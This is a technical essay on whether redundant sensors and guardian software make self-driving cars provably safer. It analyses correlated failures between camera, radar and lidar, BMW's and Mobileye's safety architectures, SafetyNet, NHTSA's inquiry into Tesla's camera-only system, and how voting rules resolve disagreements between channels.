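The same steps give 3cp² for ghosts, and the probability of either mistake is at most the sum, 6cp². To keep this below the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, p can be no higher than √(10⁻⁹ / 6c):

| c | Highest p for each channel, per hour | Hours between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 77,000 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 775,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.7 million |

Mobileye's figure of about 10⁵ hours of test data therefore holds only if c is close to 1. With c = 100, each channel has to fail one-tenth as often, and engineers need about ten times the data to show it.

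Testing each channel separately does not reveal c. Two channels cannot fail together more often than either one fails, so P(both fail) is at most p, and c = P(both fail)/p² is at most 1/p. For p = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, c could be anything up to 77,000. At that extreme, all three channels always fail together, and the vote is no better than a single camera. In 100,000 hours of testing, each channel would fail about once whether c was 1 or 77,000. Testing the channels in the same car at the same time would reveal the extreme case, but not a moderate one such as c = 100, where a given pair would fail together about once in 60 million hours.

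Weast assumes that c is 1 when he multiplies the failure rates of his two channels. If each is only as good as a human driver, with a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, he calculates that the pair is 50,000 times better. In general, adding the other channel reduces the failure rate by a factor of

p / cp² = 1 / cp

which is 50,000 for his numbers if c = 1, but 500 if c = 100. Weast also proposes testing each channel to one failure in 10,000 hours. That would give the pair an MTBF of 100 million hours, ten times his goal of 10 million, so the plan fails if c is above 10.

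### The argument from fog

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue, without measuring c, that it is small because different sensors make different mistakes. Bad weather affects cameras, for example, and metal objects affect radar. They concede that fog, heavy rain and snow affect lidar as well as cameras. But they expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report ghosts (objects that aren't there), because laser pulses reflect off particles in the air. Since they count misses and ghosts separately, a camera miss and a lidar ghost at the same moment do not count as a joint failure.

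Suppose the overturned truck lies in fog. The camera misses it, the radar detects it, and the lidar mistakes a patch of fog for an obstacle. The car brakes because two of the three channels report a hazard, even though the lidar's report is false.

In thick fog, the lidar may receive no echo from a truck and miss it, as the camera does. Software that removes false echoes from fog droplets can have the same effect if it also discards real ones. The camera and lidar then outvote the radar, the only sensor that has detected the truck.

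Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that a car in heavy fog would drive slowly, because the lidar would rate high speeds as unsafe, and that an emergency stop at low speed is not dangerous. But under their rule, an action passes if two subsystems rate it as safe, so the lidar cannot slow the car alone if the camera and radar both accept its speed. The car slows only if the camera software also recognises that it cannot see far enough, and NHTSA suspects that Tesla's software fails to do this.

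Fog can raise c even if the sensors fail independently of each other while it lasts. Suppose that 1 per cent of driving is in fog, and that each channel fails 100 times as often there as in clear weather. Measured in units of the clear-weather failure rate, the average joint failure rate is 0.01 × 100² + 0.99 × 1² = 100.99, and the average rate for each channel is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99. This gives

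c = 100.99 / 1.99² ≈ 25

An unusual scene can have the same effect as weather. The camera can miss the overturned truck because its roof is pale, and the radar can miss it because it is stationary, though these weaknesses are unrelated. Suppose that 1 hazard in 10,000 is a vehicle lying across the lane, and that the camera and radar each miss half of these and 1 in 10,000 of all other hazards, with independent misses within each group. Each channel's overall miss rate is then 1.5 in 10,000. If the misses were independent across all hazards, both channels would miss about 1 hazard in 44 million, but here they both miss about 1 in 40,000, so c is about 1,100. Vehicles lying across the lane account for only a third of each channel's misses, so an engineer who looked at either channel alone might not think them especially important.

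### BMW's safety case for traffic jams

BMW has published a method for dealing with such dependence in a product. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the safety work behind the development and approval of BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. It is a Level 3 system, so the driver can look away while it is driving but must take over when prompted.

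A "comfort channel" that fuses data from all the sensors normally drives the car. Separate channels for camera, radar and lidar each check whether the car is keeping to safety limits, such as a minimum distance from an obstacle. If the car violates two or more of these single-sensor limits, it switches to a safe fallback path. Werling and colleagues note that this design strongly resembles Mobileye's PGF.

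They show the value of separate channels with an example in which three sensors face 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians. One sensor misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the last misses two. A sensor with no misses in 1,000 encounters isn't necessarily perfect, so they estimate each miss probability as (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2). This gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss is

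p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Engineers would need about 100,000 stops without a miss to reach the same estimate by testing the complete car, so knowing how the system is built reduces the data needed by a factor of 100.

Werling and colleagues describe independence here as an assumption for a first analysis. If every pair of sensors had c = 10, the miss probability could be as high as 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and the saving would shrink to a factor of ten. With c = 100 it could reach 1.1 × 10⁻³, about the same as the best sensor alone. A test of 1,000 encounters could easily fail to reveal this dependence, because even with c = 100 it would contain only about one joint miss on average, and roughly a third of such tests would contain none.

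### Dependent performance analysis

Their framework therefore includes a step called dependent performance analysis, which replaces the single number c with a model of the causes. Werling and colleagues give the example that radar and lidar software sometimes struggles to distinguish stationary objects from the background, so both may miss the same one. The overturned truck is one such object. They also describe a car that is supposed to brake to a stop when its steering control fails. If a slippery road caused the failure, it will also make the braking worse.

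The analysis treats each dangerous situation separately, which removes some hidden dependence. For a stationary vehicle sticking out into the lane, for example, engineers measure how well each sensor detects stationary vehicles rather than traffic in general. They then look for factors that change how far away a sensor detects the vehicle.

Tests of when sensors fail can miss an important factor if they change only one factor at a time. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data, varying the obstructing vehicle's angle, its sideways offset, the car's own speed and rain. When they changed one factor at a time over 100 runs, they found no clear effect of the angle. When they ran all 16 combinations of high and low values six times each, 96 runs in total, they found that the angle mattered and that its effect depended on the car's speed. They recommend keeping even a weak factor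 in the model if it affects several sensors, because it can make them fail together.

The engineers next draw a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Rain, for example, has one arrow to the detection distance and another to the grip of the tyres. If the model treated detection distance and grip as unrelated, it would underestimate how often the car both detects an obstacle late and needs longer to stop. Where engineers have enough data on several factors together, they can estimate how those factors vary with one another. Otherwise they rely on what they know about the causes, or add a common cause to the diagram.

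In the example of the partly blocked lane, the obstructing vehicle's angle and offset and the car's speed all affect how far away each of the three sensors detects the vehicle. Two sensors have to report the obstacle before the car brakes, so it brakes at the middle of the three distances. If the sensors detect the vehicle at 90, 70 and 40 metres, the car can start braking at 70 metres, and the late sensor does not delay it. If a higher speed shortens all three distances by a third, the middle one drops to 47 metres, and the car also needs more room to stop.

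Werling and colleagues drew 100,000 random cases from this model and calculated the collision speed and risk of injury in each. They found about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ injuries above a set severity per hour, roughly ten times the budget for all situations combined. The car's initial speed accounted for most of the risk, so their remedy was to limit how much faster the car could go than traffic in the next lane. They warn that they chose the numbers to explain the method, not for realism, so the result is not a measurement of BMW's system.

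The model covers only the causes that engineers put into it. In another illustration, the chosen factors explain about 48 per cent of the variation in one sensor's detection distance (on a logarithmic scale), and the model treats the rest as random noise. If an unlisted cause, such as a dark, poorly reflecting surface, contributes to the noise in two sensors, the model will underestimate how often both detect an object late. Werling and colleagues suggest modelling the leftover errors jointly where they are related, such as the position and speed errors of a single camera system.

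Complete misses are harder to model than late detections. Engineers can learn from the distance at which a late detection happens, but complete misses are rare and give no distance. Werling and colleagues support the assumption that sensors miss independently by using different types of sensor and training the neural network for each on a separate dataset. They mention standard models for dependent failures but say the degree of dependence is hard to estimate from so few failures. For complete misses, BMW's method therefore still needs a value of c that is hard to measure.

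BMW also avoids some common causes by restricting where the system drives. At 60 km/h, with the half-second delay and braking assumed in the truck example, a car needs about 28 metres to stop, compared with 79 metres in that example. If fog cut the range of both camera and lidar to 50 metres, a car in a traffic jam could still stop within that range, but the car in the truck example could not. Werling and colleagues' worked example also assumes that the system detects extreme weather and hands over to the driver or stops. A robotaxi on a motorway can't hand over to a driver, so it has to slow down or stop.

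### How much testing redundancy saves

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculated what happens to the saving in test data when errors are not independent. They measure dependence by the correlation ρ, which is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the channels always fail together. For two channels that each fail with a small probability p,

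P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

Dividing by p² gives c ≈ 1 + ρ/p. When failures are rare, ρ is also almost exactly the probability that one channel fails given that the other has failed. With a correlation of 0.01, the guardian therefore misses about 1 in 100 of the policy's failures. At that correlation and p = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, c is about 775.

Such a guardian would be very useful, because it would reduce accidents a hundredfold. But that is not enough for Mobileye's testing argument, which depends on a reduction by a factor of tens of thousands. Improving both channels doesn't help, because the pair is still only about 100 times better than one channel alone.

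Gottschalk and colleagues put this in terms of labelled camera images. German roads had about one death per 250 million kilometres in 2019. Their most favourable estimate takes one image every 10 metres, which is 25 billion images for that distance. They triple this for 95 per cent confidence, multiply by ten to show that the car is ten times safer than human drivers, and double it to leave half of the permitted risk for causes other than perception. The cheapest labelling they consider costs about €0.78 per image:

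| What engineers test | Labelled images | Labelling cost |
|---|---|---|
| one complete system | 1.5 trillion | €1.2 trillion |
| two independent channels | 52 million | €40 million |
| two channels with ρ = 0.01 | 37 billion | €29 billion |

Two independent channels would be affordable to test, but a correlation of just 0.01 raises the cost by a factor of about 700.

Showing that the correlation is low takes about as much data as testing the pair directly. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the lidar also fails in at most 1 in 100 camera failures, engineers need about 300 camera failures without a single lidar failure among them. If the camera fails once in 77,000 hours, collecting those 300 takes 23 million hours. Testing the pair directly for the same joint failure rate takes just as long. Gottschalk and colleagues prove a similar result for ρ in general. Engineers can collect failures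 faster on a test track or in artificial fog, but only for the causes they have thought of.

Gottschalk and colleagues also ran experiments with small neural networks. Networks that classified the same images made strongly correlated errors, even when trained on separate data. To imitate different sensors, the researchers showed each of five networks three-dimensional models of handwritten digits from a different angle. The average correlation between the networks' errors was about 0.24. At least one of the five recognised the digit in 97 per cent of cases, compared with almost 100 per cent if their errors had been independent. Training the networks to make different mistakes lowered the correlation to 0.15 but made some of them much worse. The researchers concluded that, with correlations this high, using several networks would reduce the test data needed by a factor of ten at most.

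The researchers point out that these findings do not directly apply to camera, lidar and radar, which differ from one another far more than five views of one digit do. The networks also misread about a quarter of the digits, a very high error rate by driving standards. At that rate, a correlation of 0.24 corresponds to a c of only about 1.7. At an error rate of p = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, the same correlation corresponds to a c of over 18,000, so a small c measured on a mediocre system can't be assumed to hold for a good one.

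Treating c as a fixed number is a weak point, because c may change as the sensors improve. If engineers make each channel fail a tenth as often and c stays the same, joint failures must become a hundred times rarer. But if the improvements remove shared and unshared failures in equal proportion, joint failures become only ten times rarer, and c rises tenfold. It could rise even faster if engineers fix the common problems first and leave the rare scenes that are difficult for every sensor.

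### Measuring errors without a reference

Another way to reduce the cost is to do without human labels. Mario Berk of Audi and Daniel Straub of the Technical University of Munich, who also worked on BMW's framework, developed such methods with several colleagues. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) shows how to plan test drives while allowing for weather and other conditions and for dependence among perception errors. Berk et al. (2018) then outlined a way to learn each sensor's error rate from redundant sensors without a reference truth, a separate, trusted record of what was on the road. In *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019) examined whether such a reference is needed. With Marco Kryda, they later applied the idea to data from fleets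 of cars.

A simplified calculation shows how this can work. Suppose that three sensors each report whether an object is present and that their errors are rare and independent. The camera and radar disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is almost exactly the sum of their error rates. The same holds for the other two pairs, which gives

camera error rate ≈ (D₁ + D₂ − D₃) / 2

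where D₁ is the rate of disagreement between camera and radar, D₂ between camera and lidar, and D₃ between radar and lidar. If these are 3, 4 and 5 per 1,000 objects, the camera's error rate is 1 per 1,000, the radar's is 2 and the lidar's is 3. Nobody has to label anything, so a fleet of ordinary cars can collect the data.

However, this calculation can't detect the errors that the sensors share, which matter most to a guardian. Suppose that all three sensors also miss another 2 objects per 1,000 in heavy snow. Because they agree in those cases, their rates of disagreement don't change, and the calculation still gives error rates of 1, 2 and 3 per 1,000, although the real rates are now 3, 4 and 5. Engineers can include dependence in a more elaborate model, but they then need other evidence of how strong it is.

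The car's later recordings could provide some of that evidence. A truck that all three sensors missed at 80 metres may be obvious at 20 metres, so engineers could use the later data to check the earlier data. They could do this for any hazard the car came close to, unless no sensor ever detected it.

### What separate sensors still share

Using different types of sensor removes some common causes but leaves several others:

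- Bad weather can affect several sensors at once, and wet snow can cover all of them.
- Sensors in the same roof housing can get dirty together. A knock that bends the housing can put all of them out of alignment.
- People may label objects in camera images and transfer the labels to the lidar and radar data. If they overlook a type of object, the networks for all three sensors learn to ignore it. Even separate datasets like BMW's can have the same gap if the labelling instructions are the same.
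- A single calibration procedure may determine how all the sensors line up with the car. An error in it can make each channel place the truck in the next lane.
- The channels may use the same clock. If it is wrong by a tenth of a second, a car travelling at 30 metres per second will place a stationary object 3 metres from where it is.
- The channels may run on the same computer or depend on the same power supply.

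The camera, radar and lidar channels in BMW's simplified design also share inputs. All three use the same measurement of the car's speed and the same estimate of where the lane is, and Werling and colleagues leave errors in both out of the example. Suppose the speed reading in the truck example is 10 per cent too low, showing 27 metres per second when the car is travelling at 30. All three channels then calculate that the car needs 66 metres to stop instead of 79. They detect the truck perfectly and agree with each other, but they brake about 14 metres too late, and the car hits the truck at roughly 14 metres per second (50 km/h).

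Researchers have also shown that some objects can defeat camera and lidar detection at the same time.

Engineers can look for many of these causes without driving millions of hours. They can cover a sensor with mud, shift the clock, bend the mounting or falsify the speed reading, and see which channels fail. Gaps in the training data are harder to find this way, because engineers have to know what is missing before they can test for it.

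## Can a guardian that uses the same cameras be independent?

A car with only cameras can still have a guardian, but the guardian works from the same images as the policy it checks. Its value depends on why the policy failed. The guardian can catch a planning mistake, such as passing too close to a cyclist the policy had detected, but if glare hid the cyclist, the guardian can't see the cyclist either.

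### Decision errors and sensing errors

A sensing error occurs when the policy fails to detect or recognise a hazard, such as the overturned truck. In a decision error, the policy detects the hazard but chooses a bad plan. Waymo's collision with the utility pole was probably a decision error, because the software had apparently detected the pole and misjudged it.

An end-to-end policy may not produce a list of objects, which makes perception errors harder to tell apart from decision errors. Engineers can train a small network to detect trucks from the policy's internal features. If it detects the truck in the features from just before a crash, the information had reached the policy, and they can count the crash as a decision error.

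The rate of failures that get past the guardian is the sum of two parts:

rate of unprotected failures = d(1 − g) + s(1 − h)

Here d is the policy's rate of decision errors and s is its rate of sensing errors. The guardian catches a share g of the decision errors and a share h of the sensing errors.

### What SafetyNet tested

The best-known evidence for a high g comes from Level 5, the self-driving division of Toyota's Woven Planet. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes a planning network trained on 300 hours of human driving, with a rule-based fallback layer behind it. The layer rejects a path if the car could not physically follow it, if it breaks a traffic rule, for example by running a red light, or if it comes too close to the predicted position of another road user. The car then follows the most similar acceptable path, which may be an emergency stop.

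They tested the system in simulation on 80 hours of recorded driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco:

| Events per 1,000 miles | Network alone | Network and fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving too passively | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The layer prevented 95 per cent of the collisions, and it kept them rare even when the network had trained on less than 50 hours of driving. The network typically cut corners, ignored the size of large vehicles and failed to give way, which are mistakes that simple rules catch easily. But the network was far from roadworthy. It had a collision every 11 miles on its own and every 217 miles with the layer. A better network would make fewer crude mistakes, and the layer might catch a smaller share of them.

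The simulation did not test sensing errors, because both the network and the fallback layer worked from the recorded output of the car's perception software. If the software had missed a pedestrian, she would be absent from the simulation, and a car that drove through her would not register a collision. Vitelli and colleagues also drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers, and the layer was in control for about 7.9 per cent of the time. That test used live sensors but was far too short to measure rare sensing errors.

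### How the answer turns on the mix

Suppose a guardian on the same cameras catches 95 per cent of decision errors, as SafetyNet did in simulation, and 30 per cent of sensing errors. The 30 per cent is an invented figure. As in the earlier examples, the policy fails 100 times per million hours. The guardian's value then depends on how those 100 failures divide:

| Decision errors | Sensing errors | Failures left | Share caught | Mean time between failures left |
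|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 4.5 + 7 = 11.5 | 88.5% | 87,000 hours |
| 77 | 23 | 3.9 + 16.1 = 20 | 80% | 50,000 hours |
| 50 | 50 | 2.5 + 35 = 37.5 | 62.5% | 27,000 hours |
| 10 | 90 | 0.5 + 63 = 63.5 | 36.5% | 16,000 hours |

With these illustrative numbers, the car falls short of Weast's 50,000 hours for human drivers if sensing errors account for more than about 23 per cent of the policy's failures.

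The mix of decision and sensing errors also determines which improvements are worth making. If 100 errors are split evenly between the two types, a guardian that catches 95 per cent of decision errors and 30 per cent of sensing errors misses 37.5 of them. Raising its catch rate for decision errors to 99 per cent reduces the number missed to 35.5, while raising its catch rate for sensing errors to 60 per cent instead reduces it to 22.5. A guardian with its own sensor that caught 90 per cent of sensing errors would miss 7.5.

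The mix of errors can change as the policy improves. If more training cuts the policy's decision errors from 50 to 5 but leaves its 50 sensing errors alone, the total falls to 55. The guardian then catches only 36 per cent, leaving about 35 unprotected failures. If the training cuts the sensing errors to 5 instead, the guardian catches 89 per cent, leaving 6 unprotected failures.

### Degrees of separation

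Designers can separate the guardian from the policy at several points between the lens and the plan:

| What the guardian uses | Common causes it removes | Common causes that remain |
|---|---|---|
| the policy's own internal features | mistakes in planning | whatever the policy misread or the cameras did not record |
| a second network on the same images | quirks of one network, and gaps in its training data if the second network has different data | scenes that are hard for both networks, shared labelling rules, bad images |
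| geometry on the same images | gaps in training data | bad images, low contrast, errors in camera alignment |
| separate cameras | a dirty, broken or misaligned camera, a badly chosen exposure | darkness, fog, low sun |
| lidar or radar | the need for light and contrast, and with radar most of the effect of fog | a shared computer, clock or speed reading |

These options can't be strictly ranked. Separate cameras feeding a copy of the policy's network would also fail to recognise the overturned truck, while a geometric method applied to the shared images might detect it.

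**The policy's own features.** This group includes the rule-based guard that reads the policy's intermediate outputs and SafetyNet, whose two parts share a list of objects. Such a guardian helps against decision errors. It can also catch a few sensing errors, when the features contain faint evidence of a hazard that the software producing the object list left out. It cannot recover anything that the network's early layers discarded.

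An experiment with hand-written software suggests that training a second network separately would not make its failures independent of the first network's. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 programs that programmers at two universities had written separately from the same specification, and ran each on a million test inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more of them failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

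A short calculation explains how this can happen without any contact between the programmers. Let θ be the probability that a newly written program fails on a given input. On that input, two separately written programs both fail with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs,

P(both fail) = p² + variance of θ

where p is the average of θ. Independent work therefore gives independent failures only if every input is equally hard.

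Suppose the driving policy's network misses the hazard in half of the scenes of a rare, hard type, which make up 1 scene in 1,000, and in 1 in 2,000 of the others. It misses about 1 hazard in 1,000 overall, and half of those misses are in the hard scenes. A second network trained in the same way has the same overall miss rate, but it misses about 25 per cent of the hazards that the first one missed. A guardian that works differently and misses only 5 per cent of the hazards in the hard scenes would miss about 2.5 per cent of them. The aim is therefore to find a method that copes with the scenes that are hard for the policy, even if it is no better on average.

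*Beyond Accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared which images different classifiers got wrong. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, tended to fail on the same images as one another whatever their architecture, but their errors overlapped with human errors little more than expected by chance. Gottschalk and colleagues likewise found strongly correlated errors between small networks trained on separate data.

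Changing the training method helps more. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Raphael Gontijo-Lopes, Yann Dauphin and Ekin Cubuk (2021) found that the more two models' training methods differed, the less their errors overlapped. But in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. None of these studies used driving networks, but they all give reason to doubt that a second network is independent until someone has measured it.

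A guardian network can also learn from different labels than the main network. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz describe labelling camera data automatically after the drive, using later frames and a powerful sensor such as a 360-degree lidar. A network that learned from these labels where there are solid objects on the road would not need people to have a category for an overturned truck, so it would avoid a gap that two networks trained on human labels would share. While driving, it would still have only the images.

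**Geometry.** Software can measure distance or approach from images without having learned what objects look like. Stereo does so by comparing two cameras. A single camera can instead measure how fast an object grows in the image. An object of width W at distance Z appears w = fW/Z pixels wide, where f is again the focal length. If the car approaches at speed v, the image widens at a rate of fWv/Z². Dividing the width by its rate of growth gives

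w / (rate of growth of w) = Z / v

which is the time to contact. The software needs to know neither the size of the object nor its distance.

A truck 8 metres long that lies across the lane 80 metres ahead appears 200 pixels wide to a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels. If the car is travelling at 30 metres per second, the truck's image grows by 75 pixels a second, so the time to contact is about 2.7 seconds. The car in the earlier example has to brake when this time falls to about 2.6 seconds to stop in time, so the warning arrives just soon enough. Over a quarter of a second the truck's image widens by about 21 pixels, which is easy to measure. The image of a tyre half a metre wide at the same distance would widen by just over one pixel, so a one-pixel error would ruin the estimate.

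Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz include time to contact among the calculations that Mobileye builds into its software by hand, and they count redundancy of algorithms separately from redundancy of sensors. Because this geometric method isn't learned, gaps in training data, like the one that kept the policy from recognising the truck, can't make both the policy and the guardian fail. But the method has to find an edge or a pattern to follow from frame to frame. A blank pale roof has only its outline to follow, and against a pale sky the outline may be too faint, so the method may fail in the same low contrast that confused the policy.

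Giving the guardian its own cameras protects it from a stone chip, a smear or a broken cable on the policy's cameras. Separate cameras help less against sun glare, because sunlight reaches every forward-facing camera on the car from the same direction, even if the lenses are half a metre apart. A camera with a shorter exposure or a better lens hood might still record the road when the others are dazzled, but fog affects them all.

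Of the options, only lidar or radar removes causes of failure that act before light reaches a camera's pixels, such as darkness or a pale roof against a pale sky.

### What the cameras did not record

Software cannot recover what the cameras failed to record. If an empty road and a road with a truck on it produce exactly the same image, any program that works only from that image gives the same output for both. A program that brakes for the truck therefore also brakes for the empty road.

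Real images contain noise, so the same scene can produce many slightly different images. Let V measure how well anyone could possibly tell the two groups of images apart, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. Statisticians call V the total variation distance. For every program,

P(brakes | truck) − P(brakes | empty road) ≤ V

If V is 0.1, a guardian that brakes for 90 per cent of the trucks must also brake on at least 80 per cent of the empty roads seen under the same conditions. More training can bring the guardian closer to this limit but cannot raise it. The same limit applies to video, with V measured on whole sequences of frames.

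Fog reduces V gradually, because contrast falls by a constant factor with every metre. Visibility is usually defined as the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast survives, so when visibility is 50 metres, only 0.8 per cent survives at 80 metres. If the roof is 10 per cent brighter than its background, the difference reaching the camera is about 0.08 per cent. Near the top of the range of a 12-bit sensor, which records 4,096 brightness levels, that difference is about three levels. In an 8-bit image with 256 evenly spaced levels, it is about a fifth of one level.

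Some information can be lost inside the car after the sensor has recorded it. Mobileye's chip converts 12-bit raw images into several 8-bit versions with different brightness scales, which can preserve more information than a single version would. Averaging the raw values over thousands of pixels might also reveal a faint truck, although real fog is uneven and would hide some of the contrast.

Glare can remove the information altogether. Once a pixel has received as much light as it can measure, it records the maximum value, however much more arrives. If the roof and the sky both reach the maximum, the difference between them is exactly zero, and averaging does not help. According to NHTSA, Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the loss of performance in glare. If the name means that the software reads the sensor's raw counts,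 it could recover detail that image processing used to discard, but not detail from pixels that were already at their maximum.

### Cameras judging their own view

A guardian that cannot detect whether a truck lies ahead may still be able to detect that its image is poor, and slow the car until it can stop within the visible distance. With 40 metres of clear view and the braking assumed for the truck, that speed is about 20 metres per second (73 km/h). Judging whether an image is good enough should be easier than detecting a truck, because glare and fog usually affect a large part of the image.

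Tesla's cars have such a check, a degradation detection system that, according to NHTSA, the company introduced when it began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021. It is supposed to detect poor visibility and alert the driver. NHTSA opened its investigation of the system in October 2024, after four crashes, and in March 2026 upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The agency has counted nine incidents and is examining six more, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*.

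Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported to NHTSA a fatal crash from the previous November. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 7 to 70 per cent. The nine also exclude every occasion when the detector worked and nobody crashed. On the other hand, NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led the company to report too few crashes.

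In its letter of 2 July, NHTSA asks Tesla for data that would show how well camera images can be used to detect when the cameras' view is poor. It requests counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms for two versions of the detector, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", along with the thresholds at which they react. It also asks whether changes that reduced needless braking in poor visibility led to more misses, and requests any tests from before and after the 2021 switch. Finally, it asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The letter does not describe the document's contents.

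Some of the failures may be in the warning rather than the detection. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and the letter includes a question about why. A driver might miss a silent yellow message even if the detector worked perfectly. Detection quality would matter more in a robotaxi, which has no driver to warn.

NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 requests, including those about the radar document and photon counting. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the inquiry as an engineering analysis, a stage NHTSA must go through before it can pursue a recall. The evidence so far counts against assuming that camera systems reliably detect when their view is impaired, but it comes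 only from crashes, so it cannot give a failure rate.

### The reply for cameras alone

Someone who favours camera-only cars could accept that software can't recover information the cameras lost, but still argue that most failures of a good policy are decision errors, which a second program can catch using the same images. Waymo's recalls over the utility pole and the school buses give this argument some support. A guardian also needs cameras to detect some hazards, such as a red light, whatever other sensors the car carries.

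The defender can then say that most sensing errors happen with usable images, and that better networks, geometry and video can reduce them. When the images are poor, the car can slow down or stay parked, as a careful person would. A car that did this reliably would fail only in the few cases where the images looked fine but did not show the hazard.

Tesla's collision figures offer some support for the first step, because they show that a policy using only cameras can drive long distances between serious crashes. According to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), cars with the supervised system engaged travelled 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between crashes that set off an airbag, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas that people drove manually with automatic braking and similar features active. But the supervised figures measure the camera policy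 together with a fairly independent guardian, the person at the wheel. Fog and glare impair human eyes too, but if the finding about image classifiers carries over to driving, a person's errors probably overlap less with the network's than a second network's would.

In September 2026 Tesla reversed these roles with Automatic Collision Evasion, which lets the driving software take control from a person who is about to crash. Teslarati's *Watch Tesla's "guardian angel" FSD feature take over for collision evasion* (2026) reports that Elluswamy called it "a guardian angel". It can steer to avoid an imminent frontal collision on highways below 85 mph if it detects no pedestrians, cyclists or slippery surface. It can also step in when the driver seems inattentive. A camera guardian suits this job well because it does not share the driver's drowsiness or distraction. In a robotaxi, that software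 would be doing the driving, and any guardian using the same cameras would share its view.

The defender's case therefore depends on what share of failures are sensing errors and how reliably the car detects that it cannot see. Engineers can measure both by fitting lidar and radar to some test cars, letting the policy drive on cameras alone, and checking each failure against the extra sensors' recordings. The tests would need to include fog, low sun and darkness, since testing only on clear afternoons would make sensing errors look rarer than they are.

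## What the car does when the channels disagree

A guardian affects the car only when it disagrees with the policy, so designers have to decide beforehand which of the two the car follows. Musk objects to extra sensors because he thinks this question has no good answer. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) raises the same question about cars with two different channels. It also reports finding little detail in General Motors' and Waymo's safety reports about how their cars resolve such conflicts.

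### Voting with two channels and with three

Suppose that each channel misses 1 hazard in 100 and produces one ghost in 100 hours, that each ghost lasts a second, and that all errors are independent. The simplest rules then give these results:

| Rule | Hazards missed, per 100,000 | Needless braking, per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| one channel alone | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| two channels, brake if either reports a hazard | 10 | 2,000 |
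| two channels, brake only if both do | 1,990 | almost none |
| three channels, brake if any does | 0.1 | 3,000 |
| three channels, brake only if all do | 2,970 | almost none |
| three channels, brake if at least two do | 30 | almost none |

"Almost none" means less than one. With three channels, two one-second ghosts would overlap about once in 6 million hours.

With two equally good channels, no fixed rule reduces both false alarms and missed hazards compared with using one channel. If the car brakes when either channel reports a hazard, it brakes for every false alarm from either one. If it brakes only when both report a hazard, it misses every hazard that either channel misses. The only other sensible rule is to always follow the same channel, which makes the other useless. This is true whether or not the channels' errors are independent.

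Tossing a coin whenever the channels disagree doesn't help either. If each channel misses a hazard with probability m, the car misses it when both do, and in half of the cases where only one does:

m² + ½ × 2m(1 − m) = m

So Musk is right about two equally good channels that each give only a yes or a no. A third channel can break the tie. In the example, two-out-of-three voting cuts misses by a factor of 33 and almost eliminates ghosts. The same arithmetic applies to Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback design.

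Voting can miss more hazards than the best sensor alone if the other sensors are poor. If the camera misses 1 hazard in 1,000 and the radar and lidar each miss 1 in 20, two-out-of-three voting misses 2.6 in 1,000, because the radar and lidar outvote the camera when they both miss a hazard. Voting would improve on this camera only if the radar and lidar each missed less than about 3 per cent of hazards. A dependence factor of 33 between each pair of channels could also cancel the reduction in misses shown in the table.

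Julitz, Tordeux and Löwer (2022), in *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems*, note that nuclear power plants and spacecraft often use two-out-of-four voting, while carmakers mostly discuss systems with two or three channels. Their calculations cover hardware failures, but two-out-of-four voting would also cut the misses in the table to 0.4 per 100,000, still with almost no ghosts. They assume at most three kinds of sensor because of cost, so a fourth channel would probably have to share a sensor with one of the others.

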